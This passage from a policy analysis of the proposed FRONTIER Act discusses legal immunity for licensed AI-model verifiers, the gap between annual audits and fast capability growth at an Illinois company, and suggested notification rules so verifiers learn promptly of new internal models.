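Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a good argument for some protection, since one claim could bankrupt a nonprofit with 50 staff and few insurers would cover it. But this immunity would protect even grossly careless verifiers. The bill's section on assessments sets no fine for verifiers, so the main penalty for bad work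 would be losing the licence. A cap on damages would keep small organisations in business while still holding them liable for careless work.

### Audits that arrive too late

Suppose an Illinois company's auditor finishes its report each January, and the company completes a powerful internal model in March. The auditor may not examine that model until the following winter, and the public version of the report could appear in February, 11 months after training ended. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, it would have grown in that time by a factor of

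2^(11/4) ≈ 6.7.

Illinois, like California, also requires regular summaries of internal risk, but the company writes them. The auditor might find out months later that a summary left something out.

The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier a continuing duty to assess the company, so a verifier with staff on site could notice the March model in March. But the bill doesn't require on-site staff. A verifier could visit twice a year, and its seven-day deadline for a supplemental report would start only when it reached a conclusion. Regulations could require the company to tell its verifier within a few days whenever an internal model beat the previous best on an agreed set of tests. The verifier would then know when to look, and the Under Secretary could ask what it had found.
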